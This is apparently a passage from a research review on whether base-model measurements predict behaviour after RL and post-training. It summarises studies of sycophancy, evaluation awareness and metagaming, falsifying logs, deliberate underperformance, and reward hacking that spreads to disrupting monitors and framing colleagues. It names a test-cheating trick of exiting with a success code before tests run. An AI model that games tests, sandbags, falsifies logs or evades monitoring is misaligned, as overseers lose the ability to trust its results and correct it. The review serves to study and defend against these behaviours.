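All five RL-Zero scores are lower with the chat template, and the general model's score drops from 0.81 to 0.20. This is possibly because the base model has seen little of the template, so its answers in that format may reveal little about the disposition being measured. Huang and Cai found that early Olmo 3 checkpoints failed a basic comprehension check in the chat format. They also compared each base model's pattern across items in the two formats and found correlations from −0.01 to 0.89. For some base models, then, changing the labels around the conversation produces an unrelated pattern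 without any training.

The lower scores may also reflect unreliable measurement. Huang and Cai reversed the order of the answer options to check whether the Instruct and Think patterns stayed the same, but their reliability table doesn't include the RL-Zero models. If the instruction-following model's pattern depends heavily on answer order, its score of 0.33 could understate how much it inherited from the base model. High scores could reflect an answer-order bias that the base and trained models share. The scores also depend on the scale used to calculate them. With role tags, the general model's score was 0.81 using log-odds and 0.53 using probabilities.

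The method may also miss part of what RL changes, because it supplies the text up to the verdict and reads only the next word, while RL may act mainly on how a reply begins. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, trained Olmo 3 7B with 300 steps of GRPO on mathematics. The KL between the base and RL models' next-token distributions peaked at the first two tokens of the response and stayed small afterwards. RL raised the probability of one opening, a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay", from 14% to 65%. This change alone requires a KL of at least 0.7 nats, by the bound derived earlier.

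If the released RL-Zero models changed in the same way, the base model could match them closely at a fixed verdict position but still behave differently when each model writes its own reply. Wang and colleagues measured the KL on mathematics problems, and it might be distributed differently on moral questions.

The RL-Zero results come from one 7-billion-parameter base model and one released model for each kind of reward, and they cover only the moral stories. Huang and Cai's confidence intervals measure variation between questions, not between training runs, so a second mathematics run with a different random seed might score lower than 0.94.

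### Changing the pretraining data on purpose

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained several models on different data and then post-trained them identically. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was pretrained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were pretrained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

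The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action might involve deceiving the developers, acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the main set but not those in a held-out set. The last column gives rates on the main set after post-training, with an instruction in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

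| Pretraining data | Base: main questions | Base: held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | Above 9% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | Between 9% and 34% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The models still differed after identical post-training. The gap between the ordinary model and the one trained on text about aligned AI was 36 points before post-training and 25 points after, though the two measurements used different prompts. This is good evidence that pretraining data can cause lasting differences in a disposition.

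The results from Tice and colleagues are weaker evidence that a base model's measured rate predicts how models will rank after post-training. Of the four models, the one trained with documents about misaligned AI was the worst before post-training but finished better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to find and suppress.

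The timing of the documents can also change the ranking. Adding documents about aligned AI only at the end of base training affected the base model more than spreading them throughout. After post-training, however, the late version chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other version, so the better-looking base model became the slightly worse assistant. The difference is small, and each version had only one training run.

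Post-training in this experiment consisted of SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 response pairs, with no RL stage. Both datasets included safety examples, but these dealt mainly with misuse and toxic content, not with deception or power-seeking by the model itself. Base tendencies may have survived partly because post-training hardly addressed them. Tice and colleagues leave open whether they would also survive reasoning RL or more targeted safety training.

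The test also measures only which of two written actions a model chooses, and a model can choose the right one but act differently in a long task with tools. Tice and colleagues chose this format because their models were too weak for more realistic tests.

### Different assistants from the same base

Comparing assistants built on the same base can also show what they inherit, if the measurements are reliable. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, including shutdown, loss of memory and human oversight. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Nous Research's Hermes 3, share a base. Their preferences across the 15 outcomes correlated at only 0.05, while Llama's correlated at 0.60 with those of a DeepSeek model.

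This is weaker evidence than it seems that post-training determines preferences, because Hermes gave a usable answer to only 37.1% of the questions. More than half its answers were malformed, and many ran into the length limit. Its preferences correlated weakly with every other model's, at 0.26 or less, but so would a profile made up largely of noise. Hung accepts that the comparison can't separate noise from real disagreement.

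Even models that answered reliably expressed different preferences when the question format changed. Hung used five formats, including forced choices and requests for an exchange rate between two outcomes. In the five models with complete data, 87.6% of the variation specific to a model's preferences depended on the format. Only the preference about human oversight met the usual reliability standard for judging an individual case. If two formats give different preferences for the same model, a base-model measurement in one format can't be expected to predict the trained model's answers in the other.

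Huang and Cai's data include the same two 70-billion-parameter models, measured much more reliably. The reliability of each model's pattern of yielding on the moral stories was 0.93 for Meta's model and 0.89 for Hermes. With role tags, Hermes predicted Meta's pattern with a score of 0.21, and Meta's model predicted Hermes's with a score of 0.14. The shared base scored −0.01 for both. For sycophancy, at least, measurement noise alone does not explain why these two assistants resemble each other only weakly.

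Cognitive biases may be different. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) concludes that these biases originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning shifts them. According to Huang and Cai's overview, the study used a controlled cross-tuning design, which swapped fine-tuning data between different pretrained models. It tested four configurations with three random seeds each and compared the models' profiles across biases and scenarios.

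The two results don't necessarily conflict. A profile across kinds of bias is a coarser target than a pattern across 240 questions, and it may be more stable. Huang and Cai's score also removes everything that answers given without pressure can predict, which could include much of what pretraining contributes.

### Refusal, deception and power-seeking

A base model's refusal rate depends on how its reply begins. Wang and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B tended to refuse both harmless and harmful requests when they made it start with an apology. Making it start with "Okay" and a comma reduced refusals and produced more harmful answers. When it started with the opening that RL favoured on mathematics, a full stop and a blank line before "Okay", it refused more selectively, more like the post-trained models.

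Writing $c$ for the opening, the overall rate is

$$\Pr(\text{refuse}) = \sum_c \Pr(c)\,\Pr(\text{refuse} \mid c)$$

A base model's refusal rate after each way of opening a reply can still predict the trained model's behavior when its overall refusal rate does not. Suppose a model uses two openings equally often in reply to a request, and refuses 90% of the time after the first and 20% after the second. Its overall refusal rate is 55%. If RL reduces the use of the first opening to 10% and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls to 27%, even though the reward did not depend on refusals. It is an open question whether RL on mathematics changes how models open their replies to dangerous requests.

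A later post-training stage does not always undo a disposition from an earlier one. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four models to act more safely in simulated tasks with tools, then trained them to be more helpful. Compared with models trained only for helpfulness, the resulting models kept 84% of the safety gain. Both stages used DPO, and the second used the safety-trained model as its reference, which helped keep the policy close to it. The starting models were already assistants, so the result does not test whether dispositions carry over from a pretrained base.

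Plaut also found that the four assistants scored poorly on safety before this training, even though their developers had already trained them for safety. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of checking an ambiguous instruction. A low rate of harmful answers in chat therefore didn't predict cautious behaviour with tools, even in the same model.

None of these studies measures rates of refusal, deception or power-seeking in a range of base models and compares them with the rates after RL. Huang and Cai come closest in design, but they measure yielding. Tice and colleagues' questions cover deception and power-seeking, and the Olmo 3 base and RL-Zero checkpoints are public, so researchers could run that comparison without training a new model.

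## Which behaviours appear in training that base-model measurements did not show?

Evaluators sometimes find behaviours in a trained model that they did not see when testing its starting model. A language model normally gives every response some probability, so the starting model could usually have produced these behaviours. They may have been too rare to appear in the number of samples taken, or the evaluators may have tested prompts that don't elicit them. These explanations are hard to tell apart because developers rarely publish the KL divergence of the runs in which such behaviours appeared, and often omit how frequent the behaviours were in the starting model.

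### How many samples does a rare behaviour need?

The pass@k formula also gives the chance of seeing a behaviour at least once in $k$ responses. If a model shows the behaviour in a share $p$ of its responses, evaluators need about $3/p$ responses for a 95% chance of seeing it. The last column of the table compares this with a long RL run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses, with 512 in each of its 10,400 steps.

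| Rate of the behaviour | Responses needed to see it once (95% chance) | Chance that 1,000 responses miss it | Expected examples in 5.3 million responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.004% | 53,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 37% | 5,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 90% | 530 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 99.9% | 5 |
| One in 100 million | 300 million | 99.999% | 0.05 |

A test of 1,000 responses will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million behaviour, but a training run that samples about five million responses would produce it about five times, even if training never made it more common. If those responses score well, RL can reinforce them. Measuring a behaviour's rate takes more samples than seeing it once. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the rate takes about 25 examples, which means about 25,000 responses for a behaviour that occurs 0.1% of the time.

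### Mixed languages

During training, R1-Zero began to mix English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, although its reward covered only correct answers and the required format. DeepSeek links this to the base model's training on several languages, especially those two. The base model could therefore already write both, and the new behaviour was switching between them while reasoning.

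Longer responses alone can make language switching more visible. If a model has a one-in-100,000 chance of switching language at each token, about 0.5% of its 500-token answers will contain a switch, compared with about 10% of its 10,000-token chains of reasoning, even though the next-token probabilities are the same.

Response length doesn't explain every change, however. When DeepSeek ran RL on a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of words in the target language gradually declined, which longer responses alone shouldn't cause. The share stayed stable when DeepSeek added it to the reward. Mathematics scores were about the same as without the extra reward, and coding scores were slightly lower.

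DeepSeek used the same reward for DeepSeek-R1, but *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that R1 still mixes languages. When the question is in neither English nor Chinese, models distilled from R1 also mix languages more than the models they were fine-tuned from, so SFT can transfer language mixing.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the word "wait", which R1-Zero used to interrupt its own reasoning, was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at about step 8,200, which made responses much longer, so the extra text may account for part of the spike.

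### Strange words in the reasoning

OpenAI's reasoning models have developed an unusual vocabulary. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its capabilities-focused RL, before any safety training. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common in its reasoning and increasingly referred to whatever might be grading or monitoring the model from outside the scenario. Counting these words in the starting model's output would not have shown this change in meaning.

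Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, offer a theory of why reasoning text drifts. A reward for the final answer places no direct constraint on the reasoning before it, whereas SFT pulls the reasoning towards a fixed set of examples. They define drift as

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot|x))\big]$$

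and prove that it has a finite upper limit under SFT but none under RL with checkable rewards. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the maximum reward a model can reach, and suggest that readable reasoning may therefore cost performance.

The proofs support this conclusion less well than they seem to, because the human distribution comes first in the divergence. If people answer a question wrongly 20% of the time and a model does so once in a million attempts, the model's drift is at least 2.3 nats, even if all its reasoning is in perfect English. This drift grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero. But a model that writes gibberish in 10% of responses and otherwise writes exactly as people do has a drift of at most 0.11 nats. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the required drift can come entirely from the answers, and that their theorems don't establish how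 much drift practical training needs.

In their experiments, drift was greater under RL than under SFT on tasks where RL couldn't simply elicit a solution from the base model. If this holds for larger models, a low pass rate in the starting model would be a warning that its reasoning text may change, even if it is readable now.

Separate RL runs from the same model and dataset also developed different language. This makes it harder to explain why several OpenAI models share odd words. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a forum post about unreadable reasoning, notes that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use words familiar from o3, such as "marinade" and "illusions". The commenter suggests that all three may share a base model. Another possible explanation is that developers trained later models on earlier ones' outputs.

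OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents that kind of inheritance for a different habit, its models' frequent mentions of goblins. It traces the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, this reward tended to score responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other responses to the same problem. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

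The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them during training. Some of the model's responses then entered the SFT data for later models, and GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Any base model can produce an ordinary word like "goblin", so a test of the starting model could have measured its frequency, but nobody had a reason to look for it.

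### Reasoning about being tested

The best-known measurement of growing evaluation awareness comes from the same o3 run, reported in a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025. On alignment tests, which OpenAI hadn't trained the model on, the share of responses in which the model reasoned that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during the run, while the rate on capability tests stayed at zero.

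The 2% figure was measured early in the RL run, not on the pretrained base. At that rate, 149 responses have a 95% chance of including at least one example, so the behaviour was already easy to find on alignment tests. A much larger sample of capability tests might still have missed it. By the event-probability bound, the rise to 20.6% requires a KL divergence of only 0.31 nats per response on these prompts, too little to stand out in a reasoning run's total KL log.

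Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario. In a test where the model could falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. In another test, the model's reasoning about evaluation increased during training when they told it that a high score would block its deployment, but not when they told it that a low score would.

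Later training didn't remove metagaming consistently. The table compares the end of the capabilities run with the released o3.

| Test | Metagaming: end of run | Metagaming: released | Misaligned actions: end of run | Misaligned actions: released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | — | — |

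The fall in the first row could mean that the model stopped reasoning about oversight or that it stopped writing such reasoning down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which.

Capabilities training isn't the only source of evaluation awareness. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 it seems to come mostly from alignment fine-tuning. Measurements are also hard to compare between developers, because some developers show outsiders only a summary of a model's reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear evaluation awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's raw reasoning texts but only 2.6% of the summaries.

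### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during RL then behaved badly in unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow training. Anthropic's models and training environments are not public, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with open models.

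Golechha and colleagues used programming problems whose tests a model could pass with any of three tricks, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests ran. Passing the tests earned a reward of 4, whether or not the solution was genuine, and correct formatting earned 1. The models learned about the tricks in one of two ways. In the "prompted" runs, the instructions included a description of the tricks and a request not to use them. In the "document" runs, the models were first fine-tuned on about 70,000 synthetic articles and papers about the tricks, and the RL prompts did not mention them.

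Before RL and without any hints, the models that had read the documents cheated extremely rarely, and versions of the same models that had not read them never cheated in the test. After RL, both Olmo 3 models cheated reliably, but OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models never learned to. The documents and the environment had made cheating available to all four models, so a low starting rate did not determine which ones would learn to cheat.

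The table shows how often some of the most misaligned Olmo runs misbehaved in the later tests. The average covers several tests, including the two shown separately.

| Route | Model | β | Average misalignment | Disrupts a monitor | Frames a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Olmo 3 7B | 0 | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Prompted | Olmo 3 7B | 0.02 | 4.3% | 2% | 18% |
| Prompted | Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
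| Documents | Olmo 3 7B, first seed | 0 | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Documents | Olmo 3 7B, second seed | 0 | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Documents | Olmo 3 32B, first seed | 0 | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Documents | Olmo 3 32B, second seed | 0 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The evidence that cheating caused the misbehaviour is mixed. In the document runs, the 32-billion-parameter model became significantly more misaligned than a control trained the same way on problems where cheating was impossible. The evidence is weaker for the smaller model because its control also became more misaligned. Fine-tuning on the documents had already raised misalignment in two of the four models before RL, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues did not see in their models. The two seeds of the smaller model also differed by 26 points in how often they framed a colleague, a difference that no measurement of their shared starting model could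 have predicted.

A leading explanation is that training changes which character the model enacts. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, some more likely to cheat than others. Suppose a model acts as an honest programmer 99% of the time and as an unscrupulous one 1% of the time. The honest character cheats in 0.1% of responses and the unscrupulous one in 50%, so the model cheats in 0.6% overall. If RL makes the model cheat every time while keeping the cheating responses in their original proportions, 83% of its responses will come from the unscrupulous character.

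If the same mixture of characters governs the model's behaviour elsewhere, training will change its behaviour there too. Suppose the unscrupulous character frames a colleague 60% of the time when it has the chance, and the honest one never does. Training then raises the model's rate of framing colleagues from 0.6% to 50%, although no reward depended on how it treated them. Sampling about 500 responses to this kind of scenario before training would probably have revealed the behaviour, but ordinary coding tests would not have.

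If this explanation is right, permission to cheat should also limit the spread. When the prompt asks for cheating and both characters comply equally often, cheating is no longer evidence of bad character, and the mixture stays at 99 to 1. This is the idea behind inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model doesn't learn it as a general trait. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced the spread. Golechha and colleagues couldn't clearly reproduce this, and some of their highest rates of misbehaviour came from runs with inoculation prompts.

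Research on model internals also supports the character explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study of GPT-4o, found that a small number of internal features account for the behaviour and that adjusting them can produce or suppress it. Alternatively, narrow training may make a model forget its earlier safety training, since even harmless data can cause a little emergent misalignment. The character explanation also doesn't fit every change under RL. In the o3 run, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of a misaligned character, even where the model often took misaligned actions.

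### Does a KL penalty contain the spread?

The clearest evidence that a KL penalty can defend against emergent misalignment comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, with 5,400 examples in each run. They penalised KL divergence from the original instruct model, measured on the training data, and then asked the fine-tuned model general questions unrelated to that data. The last two columns show how often the model gave harmful answers of the kind it was trained on.

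| Training data | General misalignment, no penalty | With penalty | Trained behaviour, no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut general misalignment by 90% to 92%, but it also suppressed much of what the model was meant to learn from the data. To test whether it would also block harmless learning, Kaczér and colleagues created an algebra task in which the operators swap meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. On the three versions with changed meanings, ordinary SFT scored 30% to 38%, while SFT with the penalty scored 0% or 1%, no better than the model before training.

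A model can still learn some unfamiliar tasks under the penalty. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalized model scored 44.6% and the unpenalized one 41.6%. Reading a rare language may require less change to the model's existing behaviour than giving a plus sign a new meaning.

A different defence kept more of the intended learning. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% of ordinary instruction data, choosing examples that a deliberately misaligned model found much less probable than the aligned model did. This reduced general misalignment by 94% on average, let the model learn the trained behaviour about as well as it did without a defence, and didn't impair the algebra task. The added data restrain the model where aligned and misaligned models differ, whereas a KL penalty resists every change on the training data. However, the model gave more incoherent answers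 than it did with the KL penalty.

Kaczér and colleagues ran only a small RL experiment, on harmless school mathematics. GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with the penalty set at β = 0.1. They scored only 100 problems with three seeds, so the penalty may reduce accuracy by more or less than three points. They didn't test whether it prevents misalignment under RL.

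The reward-hacking runs are a more direct test, with less encouraging results. In the prompted setting, most models learned to cheat at most of the penalty strengths that Golechha and colleagues tried. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was about as misaligned with a penalty of β = 0.02 as with no penalty. But lower penalties made models learn to cheat sooner, and in some other runs they seemed to go with more misalignment.

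With the stronger KL penalty (β = 0.02), the Olmo models more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then cheated anyway. The penalty may have caused this, possibly because changing the reasoning also increases the KL divergence, so a model that cheats can diverge least by changing only the code. Golechha and colleagues compared few runs and don't claim that the penalty was the cause. If it was, a smaller KL divergence could make misbehaviour harder for a monitor to spot.

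### Forecasting behaviours that are too rare to sample

Evaluators can learn more from each prompt by estimating how probable a behaviour is, even when it never appears in a sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such estimates to predict the worst case over many more prompts than they test:

1. For each prompt, they compute the probability $p$ of a chosen harmful output or keyword directly from the model's token probabilities. Where the behaviour has many possible wordings, they sample repeatedly instead.
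2. They convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is.
4. They extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose the most dangerous 1% of prompts each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the most dangerous 0.1% at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Let $p$ be the chance for the worst prompt in a set. If this trend continues, $-\ln p$ shrinks by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then have a chance of about 1.7%, although evaluators who sampled one response to each of 1,000 prompts would probably have seen nothing.

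Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude assistants and their base models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They also tried 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and forecast the highest probability of it choosing a power-seeking or self-preserving answer. The average error was 5 percentage points, and 14 on questions where no prompt in the small sample had made such an answer the more likely one.

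The method assumes that the small sample and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and the tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts. It also forecasts the behaviour of one fixed model. On a base model, it can reveal a behaviour too rare for ordinary sampling to detect, but it cannot show whether a later reward will favour that behaviour.

After RL brings out a new behaviour, researchers can also compute the probability that the starting model gave to the same text. This is easy for a single word such as "goblin". But a plan to frame a colleague can be worded in countless ways, so the probability of any one wording is only a lower limit on how often the starting model would have produced such a plan.
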